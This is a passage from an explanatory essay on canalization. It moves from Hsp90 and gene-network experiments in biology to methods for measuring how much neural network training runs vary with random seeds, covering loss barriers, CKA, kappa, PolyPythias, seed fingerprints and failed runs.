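Biologists call the genes behind these opposite effects capacitors and potentiators. A capacitor hides the effects of other genetic variants, which lets those variants accumulate, and their effects appear when the capacitor fails. A potentiator is a gene that other variants need to have their effects. For example, some mutations make fungi resistant to drugs only if Hsp90 is working. Schell, Mullis and Ehrenreich (2016), in *Modifiers of the Genotype–Phenotype Map*, explain why wild populations are a biased sample for judging which role is more common. Under normal conditions, selection can act on a potentiated variant and may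 remove it, but a buffered variant persists because its effects are hidden. Learning how Hsp90 affects mutations in general therefore requires studying mutations that selection has not yet filtered.

### Testing new mutations in yeast

Geiler-Samerotte and colleagues did this with 94 lines of baker's yeast descended from one ancestor. Earlier researchers had put each line through 100 rounds of growth, starting every round from one randomly chosen colony. They ignored colony size, so slow-growing mutants were nearly as likely to be chosen as fast-growing ones. After about 2,060 generations, each line had gathered about four single-letter DNA changes on average, plus a larger number of changes in repetitive DNA.

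The team grew every line with and without a low dose of geldanamycin, a drug that blocks Hsp90, and photographed hundreds of cells from each. Software measured 132 features, such as the position of the nucleus and the angle of the bud. Many of these features vary together, so the team combined them into 29 composite traits. They also separated differences between lines from differences among cells of the same line, since a shortage of Hsp90 can make even genetically identical cells vary more.

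When the drug blocked Hsp90, the yeast lines became significantly more alike in 7 of the 29 traits and significantly more different in none. If Hsp90 buffers mutations, blocking it should have made the lines more different. The team then repeated the experiment with other collections of yeast.

| Yeast collection | Strains | Past selection | Differences between strains when the drug blocked Hsp90 |
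|---|---|---|---|
| Lines with new mutations | 94 | Very weak | Tended to shrink |
| Offspring of a cross between two distant strains | 78 | Acted on the variants, but not on their new combinations | Tended to shrink |
| Ale-brewing strains | 36 | Yes | Tended to grow |
| Strains from varied habitats worldwide | 24 | Yes | Tended to grow |
| A related wild species from English soil | 18 | Yes | Tended to grow |
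| Versions of that species with one set of chromosomes | 18 | Yes | Tended to grow |

This is the pattern in the calculation above. The crossed strains are especially informative because their gene variants came from natural populations and only the combinations were new. Even so, the differences tended to shrink.

The drug mostly changed how the strains ranked, and only a small part of its effect came from differences between strains growing or shrinking. For example, a strain with an unusually wide bud angle in normal conditions might have an unusually narrow one with the drug. Epistasis, in which the effect of one gene variant depends on another gene, can rearrange the differences between strains without changing their total. In that case, neither "capacitor" nor "potentiator" describes Hsp90 well. Schell and colleagues prefer to call it a "global modifier," meaning a gene that alters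 the effects of many others in any direction.

Geldanamycin could have acted in some way unrelated to Hsp90, so the researchers also treated some of the lines with radicicol, an Hsp90 blocker with a different chemical structure. The lines' responses to the two drugs had a median correlation of 0.95, compared with 0.76 between their responses to geldanamycin and to a shorter period of growth. Slower growth alone is therefore a poor explanation of geldanamycin's effects.

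Geiler-Samerotte and colleagues conclude that biologists should stop describing Hsp90 as an agent of genetic canalization. Their experiment measured cell shape in a single-celled organism with Hsp90 partially blocked, so it does not rule out a buffering role for some traits in animals. But the earlier fly, plant and fish experiments cannot establish such a role either, because they relied on variation that selection had already filtered. Richardson and colleagues had already reached the same negative conclusion in 2013 about another suspected buffer, a protein that helps package DNA, using a very similar design.

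### Buffering against accidents

Even genetically identical flies vary because of developmental noise and small differences in their environment. These accidents are not inherited, so selection cannot have removed the ones with large effects. Testing whether Hsp90 buffers them therefore avoids the main objection.

In *Control of Canalization and Evolvability by Hsp90*, Milton, Ulane and Rutherford (2006) crossed flies from one inbred strain with nine inbred lines from a wild population. From each cross they took 50 males with a defective copy of the Hsp90 gene and 50 with normal copies. The two groups were otherwise almost genetically identical and had grown up in the same vials.

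A fly normally has four large bristles on a small plate at the back of its thorax. Eight of 450 flies with normal Hsp90 had the wrong number, compared with 35 of 450 with the defective copy. Variation rose among flies of the same genotype as well as between genotypes, so for this trait a shortage of Hsp90 did increase sensitivity to random events during development. Wing size did not become more variable, and neither did the numbers of several kinds of bristle that normally differ from fly to fly. *HSP90 AND THE QUANTITATIVE VARIATION OF WING SHAPE IN DROSOPHILA MELANOGASTER* (Debat, Milton and colleagues, 2006) likewise found no sign that reducing Hsp90 exposed hidden genetic differences in wing shape.

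The affected traits hardly vary in normal flies, and they change in whole steps when a signal crosses a threshold. As with *Fgf8* and the mouse face, weakening the signal moves flies from a flat part of the curve that relates signal to trait to a steep part, where the same accidents have larger effects. If flies start near an upper threshold, weakening the signal moves them away from it, and abnormalities become rarer. Rutherford and colleagues report both patterns. So whether Hsp90 increases or reduces variation depends on where a trait sits on its curve, which is why Milton and colleagues doubt that Hsp90 evolved as a general "canalization gene."

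### Robustness without a dedicated buffer

If traits owe much of their stability to the pathways that produce them, canalization might arise without a special buffering gene. In *Waddington's canalization revisited*, Siegal and Bergman (2002) tested this possibility with simulated networks of genes that switch one another on and off.

Each simulated individual had ten genes. Its genotype was a matrix $W$ in which the entry $w_{ij}$ gave the effect of gene $j$'s product on gene $i$. A positive number meant activation, a negative number repression, and zero no connection. The activity of gene $i$ at step $t$ was a number $s_i(t)$ between −1 (fully off) and 1 (fully on). Development consisted of applying one rule repeatedly:

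$$s_i(t+1) = f\Big(\sum_{j} w_{ij}\,s_j(t)\Big), \qquad f(x) = \frac{2}{1+e^{-ax}} - 1.$$

The sum is the total influence on a gene, and $f$ converts it into a new activity level. Siegal and Bergman mostly set $a$ to 100, which makes $f$ almost a switch. A total slightly above zero turns the gene fully on, and one slightly below zero turns it fully off.

All individuals in a simulation began development with the same pattern of activity. If the pattern settled within 100 steps, it became the individual's phenotype. If it kept changing, for instance by cycling, development had failed and the individual left no offspring.

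The population started as 500 copies of one random network that settled. Each child inherited each row of its matrix from one of its two parents, chosen at random. Mutation then replaced an entry with a new random number in roughly one child in ten. Siegal and Bergman repeated this for 400 generations.

To measure canalization, they changed one nonzero entry in an individual's matrix, ran development again, and calculated the distance between the original phenotype $s$ and the new one $s'$:

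$$D = \frac{1}{4N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(s_i - s_i')^2,$$

where $N$ is the number of genes. The distance is 0 if nothing changed and 1 if every gene flipped from one extreme to the other. They made ten such changes to each of the 500 individuals and averaged the results. A lower average means stronger canalization against mutation. The changes were new and random at every stage, so past selection could not bias the measurement as it biases comparisons of wild strains.

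When selection favored one particular phenotype, sensitivity to mutation fell sharply within a few generations. It also fell when Siegal and Bergman accepted any phenotype, provided that the network settled, even though the phenotypes then drifted far from the original. Parents with a high share of stable offspring still had an advantage. To remove that advantage, another version had every chosen pair keep producing offspring until one was stable, and sensitivity still fell.

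Robustness arose because networks had to settle in every generation, even after their matrices had changed. A network that only just settles will have many offspring that do not. Lineages tend to last if their networks still settle after mutation and the mixing of parents' genes, and these networks also tend to keep the same final pattern. For example, if a gene's inputs add up to a large positive number, the gene switches on promptly, and replacing one input will rarely make the total negative, so the large total both makes development reliable and protects its result.

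Siegal and Bergman also compared networks with an average of 14.4, 40 and 75 percent of all possible connections, running 100 simulations of each type. After 400 generations, networks with more connections were less sensitive to mutation. The most connected networks were not especially robust at the start, but they improved the most, with the share of mutations that left their development stable rising from 73 to 95 percent. This is probably because a gene in the sparsest networks has only one or two inputs, so replacing one can easily flip the gene. A gene in the most connected networks has seven or eight, and once most of them push in the same direction, replacing one has little effect.

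The model still includes selection, since unstable networks die out. Siegal and Bergman concede that cases where development must be stable but its result does not matter are hard to find in nature. But their simulations show that canalization can evolve without selection for a best phenotype, and that no gene has to specialize in buffering.

Real embryos also spread buffering across a network. Early in a fly's development, the gap genes divide the embryo into broad regions. They respond to proteins from the mother, and the distribution of these proteins varies somewhat between embryos. The gap genes also repress one another, which places the boundaries between regions more consistently than the mother's proteins could alone. *Canalization of Gene Expression and Domain Shifts in the Drosophila Blastoderm* attributes this stability to attractors, which are patterns of gene activity that the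 system moves toward from a range of starting points. They correspond to the valley floors in Waddington's landscape. Removing one gap gene would probably disturb the boundaries, but that would not show that this gene alone provides the buffering.

### Claims about buffers

Evidence that a mechanism reduces variation does not show that it evolved to do so. Natural selection can easily favor resistance to environmental disturbance. Resistance to mutation is harder to explain because, as Siegal and Bergman note, strong selection for one phenotype also removes much of the genetic variation that would make a buffer against mutation useful. Resistance to mutation may instead be a by-product of resistance to environmental disturbance or of the need for stable development. Hsp90's original function was almost certainly to fold proteins and refold them after stress, and any effect on variation could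 have followed from that. Similarly, a component of a training recipe may make runs more alike even though engineers adopted it only because it speeds up training.

To test whether a component is a buffer, researchers have to apply the same perturbations with and without it, using perturbations that nobody has already screened with the component in place. Suppose that engineers train a network with a normalization layer, try many learning rates, and keep the ones that work. They then remove the layer, and half of the remaining learning rates fail. These failures don't show that the layer is a buffer, because the engineers have repeated the mistake of studying only the survivors. Some of the discarded learning rates might work only without the layer. A fair test would try the full range of learning rates on both versions. Random seeds make the comparison easier, as long as nobody has discarded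 the seeds that gave bad results.

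## How can we measure whether training is canalized?

Researchers can perturb training by repeating whole runs with different random choices, or by copying a partly trained network and disturbing one of the copies. Either way, they need a way to measure how much the finished networks differ.

### Repeating whole runs

To find out how much one source of randomness matters, researchers hold the others still:

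1. Give each source its own seed. The usual sources are the initial weights, the order of the data, and augmentation (random changes to training examples, such as flipping an image).
2. Fix every seed except one.
3. Train many networks, changing only that seed.
4. Measure the spread of the results.

Summers and Dinneen (2021) did this in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, with 100 runs per source. Their networks sorted small photographs from CIFAR-10, a standard dataset, into ten categories.

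Training runs with identical seeds can still produce different networks. Graphics processors often perform operations in a varying order to save time, which changes the rounding. No seed controls this noise, so researchers can only switch it off, which slows training. When Summers and Dinneen fixed every seed but left the noise on, accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.22 percentage points. When they switched the noise off and varied only the initial weights, it was 0.23. Without a deterministic control, they could have attributed the effect of the noise to the initial weights. The control is to train twice with every seed fixed and check that the two networks are identical.

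This design shows whether one source alone can produce a spread, but not how much each source contributes to the total. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets*, trained 4,000 networks for 64 passes through the data with only the initial weights varying, and found a standard deviation of 0.158 points. Varying all three sources gave 0.160. With only four passes, the figures were 0.38 and 0.45, so the other sources did add to the spread in that case.

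Summers and Dinneen explain the overlap by showing that almost any change is enough to produce a similar spread. Altering one initial weight by the smallest amount the computer could represent produced about as much spread as any other source. In long runs, therefore, the design mostly measures how strongly training amplifies differences, whatever their origin.

### Disturbing a copy

The spawn-and-perturb experiment applies one controlled disturbance at a chosen moment. Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, give the procedure:

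1. Train a network up to some step $t$.
2. Copy it, and add a small change to the weights of one copy.
3. Finish training both copies with the same data order and the same augmentation.
4. Measure how far apart they end up.

Repeating this with different values of $t$ shows how sensitivity changes during training; it is generally greatest near the start. Repeating it with larger and smaller changes shows how much disturbance a network can absorb. Kwok and colleagues scale each change to the size of the network's initial weights, so a magnitude of 0.01 means about 1 percent of that size in any architecture.

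The design adapts an older one from *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Frankle et al., 2019), in which two identical copies of a network train with different data orders and augmentation. The older design shows how a network responds to ordinary training noise from step $t$ to the end. Using a single disturbance instead separates the network's sensitivity at step $t$ from the effect of later noise.

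The effect of a disturbance also depends on its direction. Kwok and colleagues disturbed the weights either by moving them as one extra batch of data would or by adding random noise to all of them. Networks generally withstood the random noise better, so resistance to one kind of disturbance does not guarantee resistance to another.

The control is a pair of undisturbed copies, which should finish training exactly alike. Kwok and colleagues confirmed that theirs did. They needed to check this because changing a single weight at the start, by less than the hardware noise, was enough to make two networks diverge.

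### Distance between weights

The simplest measure treats each network's weights as a point in space and takes the straight-line distance:

$$d(\theta,\theta') = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i(\theta_i-\theta'_i)^2}.$$

A distance of zero means identical networks, but a large distance may mean very little. Consider a network with one input $x$ and two hidden units, each of which outputs zero when its own input is negative:

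$$f(x) = 3\max(0,x) + 1\max(0,-x).$$

Suppose a network has two hidden units, with weights 1 and −1 going in and 3 and 1 coming out. Swapping the units gives −1 and 1 going in and 1 and 3 coming out. The network still computes the same function, but the Euclidean distance between the two lists of weights is 4.

Real networks can also move far apart with little effect on the loss. Kwok and colleagues took a network trained on one set of images and trained two copies of it on another set, disturbing one copy slightly at the start. The copies ended about 39 apart, but every network on the straight line between them had a similarly low loss.

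### Loss barriers and permuted neurons

That second comparison is the loss barrier. Researchers mix the weights of two networks in varying proportions, test each mixture, and find the largest excess over the loss expected from the endpoints:

$$B = \max_{0\le\alpha\le1}\Big[L\big((1-\alpha)\theta+\alpha\theta'\big)-(1-\alpha)L(\theta)-\alpha L(\theta')\Big].$$

Suppose two networks have losses of 0.10 and 0.12, and the network halfway between them has a loss of 0.90. The excess there is $0.90 - 0.11 = 0.79$. The barrier is at least that high, and higher if another mixture has a larger excess. Kwok and colleagues test 11 evenly spaced points, so they could miss a narrow peak. Some researchers instead subtract the plain average of the two endpoint losses at every point, which makes almost no difference when those losses are close.

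If the barrier is near zero, the networks are "linearly mode connected." Even when the barrier is high, a curved path between the networks may keep the loss low throughout. Kwok and colleagues use straight lines partly because earlier work suggests that such curved paths may connect most or all trained networks. If so, finding one would hardly distinguish one pair from another.

The barrier has the same weakness as distance when units change places. Halfway between the two versions of the toy network, both incoming weights are zero, so the output is zero for every input. The two versions therefore have a barrier between them, even though they compute the same function.

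Permutation matching tries to remove this problem by reordering the hidden units of one network to bring its weights, or its units' responses, as close as possible to the other network's. Researchers then measure the barrier again. In the toy example, swapping the units back reduces both the distance and the barrier to zero.

*On Linear Mode Connectivity of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures* (2025) calls two networks connected up to permutation if *some* reordering brings the barrier close to zero. Large networks have too many possible orderings to try them all, so a search algorithm may miss one that works. Failing to find one therefore doesn't show that the networks aren't connected.

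How well matching works depends on the network. According to *BUMP* (Kiss, Muntag and colleagues, 2026), researchers conjectured in 2022 that reordering would connect any two networks trained in the standard way from different starting points. The first demonstration, in 2023, needed networks 16 to 32 times wider than usual. By allowing other changes besides reordering, researchers later extended the result to more kinds of network, and by 2025 to transformers, the architecture behind language models. In the *BUMP* experiments, networks of one or two times the standard width still had large barriers after matching.

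Kwok and colleagues found that matching did not reduce the barriers in their spawn-and-perturb experiments on image networks. They argue that the perturbed copies had probably learned different functions, since matching usually helps at least somewhat even with networks that start from unrelated weights. They acknowledge that a better matching algorithm might lower the barriers.

### Internal structure

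Centered kernel alignment, or CKA, compares how two networks represent the same inputs. Researchers record the responses of a layer's units to a set of inputs and subtract each unit's average. From these responses they build a table $K$, whose entry $K_{ij}$ measures how similarly the layer responds to inputs $i$ and $j$. They build a table $M$ for the other network in the same way and calculate

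$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\sum_{ij}K_{ij}M_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{ij}K_{ij}^2\;\sum_{ij}M_{ij}^2}}.$$

The result is 1 if the tables have the same pattern and 0 if they are unrelated. Kwok and colleagues report the angle whose cosine is CKA, so a larger number means the tables differ more.

For layers with one unit, CKA is the squared correlation between the units' responses. If one unit responds to four pictures with 1, 1, −1 and −1, and another responds with 2, 0, 0 and −2, their CKA is 0.5. A third unit that responds with −3, −3, 3 and 3 has a CKA of 1 with the first, because it separates the pictures in the same way.

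Reordering a layer's units leaves the table unchanged, so CKA can compare layers without matching their units, even when the layers differ in size. But the result depends on the chosen layer and inputs, and a few strongly varying patterns can dominate it. CKA also doesn't measure whether the rest of the network uses the information in a layer.

Causal tests address that last problem. Researchers identify a circuit in one network, disable it or replace its activity with activity recorded on a different input, and observe how the outputs change. They then repeat the test on the apparent counterpart in another network. Suppose disabling a component lowers accuracy from 98 to 40 percent in one run, while disabling a component with nearly identical responses in another run lowers it from 98 to 97 percent. The first network depends on its component far more than the second does.

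These tests also have limits. When researchers disable one component, others may take over, making the disabled one look unimportant. The tests also cover only the circuits researchers have thought to look for. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how networks work internally, cautions that explaining a mechanism in one trained model does not establish that it works the same way in another.

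### Outputs

Disagreement is the share of inputs on which two networks give different answers. In Summers and Dinneen's experiment, networks with different initial weights had nearly equal accuracy, around 90 percent, but pairs of them disagreed on 10.7 percent of the test images.

Disagreement between runs depends on their accuracy. Jordan proves, based on earlier work by Jiang and colleagues, that the average disagreement between runs equals their average error rate if the runs are well calibrated as a group. This means, for example, that of the images that 30 percent of runs label "cat," about 30 percent are cats. The condition often holds approximately, so a more accurate recipe will tend to show less disagreement simply because it makes fewer mistakes.

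Disagreement also doesn't measure differences in confidence. Two networks that give "cat" probabilities of 51 and 99 percent agree, while two that give it 51 and 49 percent may disagree. Summers and Dinneen therefore also calculated the correlation between the networks' full outputs.

Some agreement is due to chance, especially when a few answers are very common. In 1960 the psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed a correction, now called Cohen's kappa:

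$$\kappa = \frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}.$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if each model kept its overall mix of answers but assigned them to questions at random. Suppose two models both choose A on 40 percent of questions, B on 30, C on 20 and D on 10. Chance agreement is $0.4^2+0.3^2+0.2^2+0.1^2 = 0.30$. If the models agree on 65 percent of questions, kappa is $0.35/0.70 = 0.5$.

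Kappa can be low even when models usually agree. If two models each answer "yes" 95 percent of the time and agree on 92 percent of questions, kappa is only about 0.16. Models can also have a high kappa even if their errors are unrelated, because they agree whenever both are right. Two models that are each right 90 percent of the time, on questions with ten equally common answers, will have a kappa of about 0.79 or more. To find shared mistakes, researchers have to look separately at the questions the models get wrong.

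Both measures work on any set of inputs, whether familiar or off-distribution.

### Does a barrier mean a different mechanism?

*Mechanistic Mode Connectivity* (Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues, 2023) proposes that a loss barrier between two networks shows that they solve a task in different ways, which would make the barrier more useful. The paper defines two networks as mechanistically similar if both are unaffected by the same changes to the input, such as a new background.

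In one experiment, researchers added a small box to CIFAR-10 images, with its position indicating the correct category. Networks trained on these images relied on the box, while networks trained without boxes ignored it. Even after matching their neurons, there was a loss barrier on the straight line between the two kinds of network in weight space, although curved paths with low loss connected them.

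This shows that networks with different mechanisms can have a barrier between them. Conversely, Lubana and colleagues conjecture that if a barrier remains after allowing for every symmetry of the architecture, the mechanisms must differ. A symmetry is a change to the weights, such as swapping two units, that doesn't change the function the network computes. They proved the conjecture only for a simple network with one hidden layer.

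To test the conjecture more directly, they took networks trained on images with boxes and fine-tuned them on images without boxes. At a high learning rate, a barrier appeared between the old and new networks, and the new ones stopped relying on the box. At lower rates, there was usually no barrier and the networks kept relying on the box.

They also designed a training method to create a barrier. In one comparison, ordinary fine-tuning at a low learning rate reached 75.8 percent accuracy on images without boxes, and the new method reached 74.1 percent. When the boxes were in random positions, ordinary fine-tuning reached 17.5 percent and the new method 73.4 percent. But the method also trains the network directly to ignore the box, so its success doesn't show that creating a barrier is enough.

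A loss barrier that remains after matching two networks' units could still come from a symmetry that the matching did not cover. *Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry* (2025) proves that, in some networks, the loss between two equally good solutions related by a symmetry can be arbitrarily high, even after reordering units in the first two layers. Reordering the other layers might still lower it, and ordinary training may seldom reach such solutions.

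The absence of a barrier is also weak evidence. *Understanding AI from the Inside* notes that it does not guarantee that two networks use the same mechanism, and Kwok and colleagues found that networks with no barrier between them still had different internal representations. A barrier is therefore a reason to investigate further. Testing the networks on changed inputs, as Lubana and colleagues did, gives better evidence of what they rely on, but only for the changes tested.

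### When a standard deviation misleads

Suppose that in ten runs of one recipe, five score 60 percent and five score 80 percent. The mean is 70 and the standard deviation is about 10.5, but no run scored near 70. Ten runs spread evenly between 54 and 86 percent would have nearly the same mean and standard deviation.

These are different kinds of variation. In Waddington's landscape, the first recipe corresponds to two steep valleys and the second to one broad plain. When results fall into groups, it is useful to measure the number of groups, the share of runs in each, and the variation within each.

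Researchers should plot the results, with one dot per run if there are few runs and a histogram if there are many. Jordan plotted histograms of 60,000 runs for each length of training. A small sample can miss a group of runs entirely. If 5 percent of runs fail badly, a sample of ten will include no failures about 60 percent of the time.

### Comparing two recipes

The biological definition suggests a usable criterion: *recipe A is more canalized than recipe B for trait T under perturbation P if the same P spreads T less in A than in B.*

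Suppose that T is accuracy and P is a change of seed. Ten runs of A have a standard deviation of 0.2 points, and ten runs of B have one of 0.6. The ratio of their variances is

$$\frac{0.6^2}{0.2^2} = 9.$$

If the scores are normally distributed and the recipes' true variances are equal, a ratio above about 4.0 or below about 0.25 would occur only 5 percent of the time. A ratio of 9 is therefore good evidence that A is more canalized in this respect. With ten runs each, one standard deviation has to be about twice the other to pass this test. The threshold is unreliable when scores are not normally distributed, and it does not apply when they fall into two groups.

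A limited test set also adds spread, because a network may happen to get a few more borderline examples right without being any better on new data. Jordan derives a correction:

$$\hat\sigma^2 = \frac{n}{n-1}\Big(\mathrm{Var}(e)-\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i=1}^n v_i\Big).$$

Here $e$ is a run's error rate on $n$ test examples, and $v_i$ is the variance between runs in whether they get example $i$ wrong. The sum is the spread in error rates we would see if errors on different examples were unrelated, so what remains after subtracting it reflects real differences in quality between runs.

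The correction can change a comparison considerably. Jordan fine-tuned two sizes of BERT, a 2018 language model, 1,000 times each to judge whether pairs of sentences have the same meaning. The standard deviation of test-set accuracy was 0.80 points for the smaller model and 2.24 for the larger, a variance ratio of about 8. After correction, the standard deviations were 0.21 and 2.08, which raises the variance ratio to about 100. By the criterion, the smaller model's accuracy on this task is much more canalized against changes of seed.

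The recipes should also reach similar performance. A recipe whose networks label every picture "cat" would have the same accuracy in every run, so it would count as perfectly canalized even though it is useless. When Kwok and colleagues compared recipes for CIFAR-10, they trained every network to 88 to 90 percent accuracy, so differences in sensitivity were unlikely to come from some networks having learned much less than others.

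## Do runs with different seeds end up behaving alike?

Apart from a few that fail outright, runs of the same recipe usually reach almost the same accuracy on familiar data, though they answer many individual questions differently. They differ more on unfamiliar data, and some runs have skills that others lack.

### Accuracy on familiar data

Accuracy varied little across Jordan's long CIFAR-10 runs. Over 60,000 runs of 64 passes through the training data each, it averaged 94.42 percent with a standard deviation of 0.15 points, and the best and worst runs were 1.4 points apart. In these long runs, varying one source of randomness spread accuracy almost as much as varying all of them.

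Most of this spread came from the particular images in the test set. Jordan divided the 10,000 test images into halves to see whether runs that did well on one half also did well on the other. After 64 training passes, the top quarter of runs on the first half beat the average on the second by only 0.02 points, and the best run on the first half was no better than average on the second. For these runs, correcting for the limited size of the test set reduced the standard deviation from 0.149 to 0.033 points. After only four passes, the corrected standard deviation was 0.52 points, so short runs did differ in quality.

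Long training runs reach such similar accuracy because a network's errors on different test images are nearly independent. Of the 60,000 networks, 36.2 percent classified one difficult image correctly, and 60.7 percent classified another correctly. If the two results were independent, 21.97 percent of networks would get both right, and 21.83 percent did. Only five of the nearly 50 million pairs of test images deviated from independence by two percentage points or more.

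Jordan also proves that some spread on a test set is unavoidable if runs are well calibrated as a group, because they then have to split on the uncertain images. For a task with two classes, and runs of nearly equal true quality,

$$\mathrm{Var}(e) \approx \frac{\bar e}{2n},$$

where $e$ is a run's error rate on $n$ test examples and $\bar e$ is the average across runs. With an error rate of 5 percent and 10,000 examples, the standard deviation is about 0.16 points. The formula closely predicted the spread in 511 two-class versions of CIFAR-10.

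### Equal scores, different answers

Independent errors also explain how runs can have the same score but give different answers. Suppose a test has 10,000 two-choice questions. Every run gets half of them right, and on each of the others a run has an even chance of being right, independently of the rest. Accuracy averages 75 percent, with a standard deviation of only

$$\frac{\sqrt{5000 \times 0.25}}{10000} \approx 0.35 \text{ points}.$$

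Yet any two runs give different answers to about 2,500 questions. Each run gets some questions right that the other gets wrong, and these differences cancel out. If the two answers are equally common, kappa between runs is $(0.75-0.5)/(1-0.5) = 0.5$.

Real language models also settle at a kappa of about 0.5, at least on some tests. Pythia is a family of language models whose developers released checkpoints from throughout training. To study repeatability, *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) added nine runs to the original one at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights, for a total of 50. Every run trained for 143,000 steps on the same collection of English text, about 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). A new seed changed both the initial weights and the makeup of the batches, so the experiment cannot separate their effects.

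The team tested the models on eight sets of questions. On four of these, models of every size performed at chance level. On the other four, runs of the same size had similar accuracy, with two exceptions, but they agreed much less on individual answers. On two sets of science questions, each run's agreement with the seed-0 run, measured by kappa, peaked near 0.7 around step 1,000, fell to about 0.5 by step 10,000, and stayed there. Meanwhile, each run's answers moved steadily closer to its own final answers, so the runs were settling on different answers.

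Scores on tests of gender bias varied widely between seeds. Van der Wal and colleagues suspect this reflects unreliable tests more than real differences in bias. Some of the tests are small or contain poor questions.

### Agreement during training

Van der Wal and colleagues suspect that kappa peaked early because all the models chose the same wrong answers by default at that stage. The peak therefore probably doesn't show that the runs had learned the same things.

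A finer measurement supports this explanation. To compare the probabilities that different runs assign to the next token, Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, took five PolyPythias seeds at each size and calculated the Kullback–Leibler divergence between pairs of runs:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_s p(s)\log\frac{p(s)}{q(s)}.$$

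Here $p(s)$ and $q(s)$ are the probabilities that the two runs give to token $s$. The divergence is zero when the runs assign identical probabilities, and it grows as they move apart. It rose and fell in four phases:

| Training steps | The models' predictions | Agreement between seeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0–16 | Give every token nearly the same probability | Hardly changes |
| 16–256 | Approach the overall frequency of each token | Rises sharply |
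| 256–2,000 | Begin to depend on context | Falls sharply |
| After 2,000 | Use context better | Rises slowly, and faster in larger models |

Agreement peaked when the models had learned little except which tokens are common. Kappa peaked somewhat later, probably for a similar reason. Loss kept falling throughout, so between steps 256 and 2,000 every run was getting closer to the statistics of real text while moving away from the other runs. Runs of the smallest models never regained that agreement and finished training about as far apart as they had started.

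Agreement also varied widely between kinds of words. The runs agreed well on common tokens and on function words such as "the" and "of," and less well on nouns, verbs and adjectives. On rare tokens, fully trained runs agreed less than untrained ones, which all gave nearly equal probabilities to every token.

Fehlauer and colleagues used only 4,662 tokens of English text for the main comparison, but they found much the same four phases when the models had to choose between grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. The last two phases also appeared in MultiBERT, a family of models that fill in missing words instead of predicting the next one.

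### Traces of a seed in generated text

These differences are large enough for software to detect in a model's writing. In *Natural Fingerprints of Large Language Models*, Suzuki, Ri and Takase (2025) trained three billion-weight models on the same 100 billion tokens with different seeds. The models scored almost identically on standard tests. The researchers then had each model continue the openings of web pages and trained classifiers to recognize which model had written a text.

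A classifier that saw only word frequencies was right 44.5 percent of the time, and a more capable one 46.1 percent, where chance was 33.3 percent. A single guess is therefore weak evidence, but if errors on different texts are independent and fall evenly on the two wrong models, a vote over 200 texts from the same model will almost always identify it. For comparison, a classifier trained to recognize six models from different developers was right 85 percent of the time, where chance was 16.7 percent. Different training data and recipes therefore make models much easier to tell apart than different seeds do.

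When only the initial weights varied, the two classifiers scored 38.0 and 39.9 percent. When only the data order varied, the word-frequency classifier did about as well as when both varied. So data order seems to affect a model's vocabulary more than its initial weights do, though with three models per condition this could partly be due to chance.

Initial weights may affect a trained model's outputs more directly. *Transformers Are Born Biased* (2026) proposes identifying a model's origin by feeding it random numbers in place of text and noting which of its outputs are consistently high. The method relies on random initialization favoring certain outputs and on that preference surviving training. If both hold, another model with the same preferences probably came from the same initial weights.

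### Runs that fail

The two PolyPythias exceptions both had 410 million weights. Van der Wal and colleagues flagged runs whose final accuracy was more than two standard deviations from the mean for their size. With ten runs per size, that rule can miss failures. If two of the ten fail equally badly and the other eight are identical, the failures raise the standard deviation enough that neither is flagged. But the two exceptions were also the only runs with loss spikes (sudden jumps in the training loss), which is separate evidence that they were abnormal.

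The team also fitted a statistical model that assigned each checkpoint to one of five states, based on summary measures of the weights. Normal runs passed through the states in order, while the two outliers returned to earlier ones. The outliers left the usual sequence long before their accuracy dropped. The method was of little use as an early warning because it needed at least 120,000 of the 143,000 steps to predict final performance reliably.

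Failure was more common in *Through the Looking Glass* (Oskin, 2026), which trained eight networks with the architecture of GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model, using a recipe Oskin describes as ordinary. Only the initial weights and data order differed between runs. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing among, so lower is better. Five runs reached perplexities between 19.0 and 19.7. The other three finished at 21.6, 24.4 and 39.5, and also did worse on a test of predicting the last word of a passage.

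Three failures in eight runs are consistent with a true failure rate anywhere from about 9 to 76 percent. Even with a range that wide, reporting only the five successful runs would have been misleading, because readers would have concluded that this recipe was highly canalized. Oskin also listed the failures because they looked easier to interpret than the successful models, so choosing models for readability would have favored broken ones.

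### Unfamiliar data

Jordan also trained 1,000 networks on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, and tested them on several sets of images. The figures below are standard deviations between runs, in percentage points, corrected for the limited size of each set.

| Test images | Spread in accuracy |
|---|---|
| Held-back ImageNet photographs | 0.034 |
| ImageNet-V2: new photographs selected to match the original ones | 0.071 |
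| ObjectNet: objects in unusual positions and settings | 0.179 |
| ImageNet-R: paintings, cartoons and other renditions | 0.181 |
| ImageNet-Sketch: drawings | 0.257 |

The variance on drawings was about 57 times the variance on held-back photographs, but the differences were modest in absolute terms. Jordan estimates that a typical group of 50 runs would include two whose accuracy on drawings differed by more than a percentage point.

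No run was generally better than the others at handling unfamiliar pictures. A run's accuracy on drawings was almost unrelated to its accuracy on ObjectNet. It was weakly related to accuracy on ImageNet-R, probably because ImageNet-R also contains many sketch-like images. The seed's effect therefore depends on how the new data differ from the training data.

Language researchers had already seen larger differences. McCoy, Min and Linzen reported in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, first released in 2019, that copies of BERT with similar scores on a standard test handled unfamiliar sentences very differently. D'Amour and colleagues (2022) called this problem underspecification, meaning that the training data and the usual test score do not determine a single solution. The same recipe can therefore produce models that score similarly well on that test but behave differently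 elsewhere. Juneja and colleagues (2023) found that runs can fall into distinct clusters according to whether they rely on shortcuts, superficial cues that happen to work on the training data.

### Skills that some runs learn and others do not

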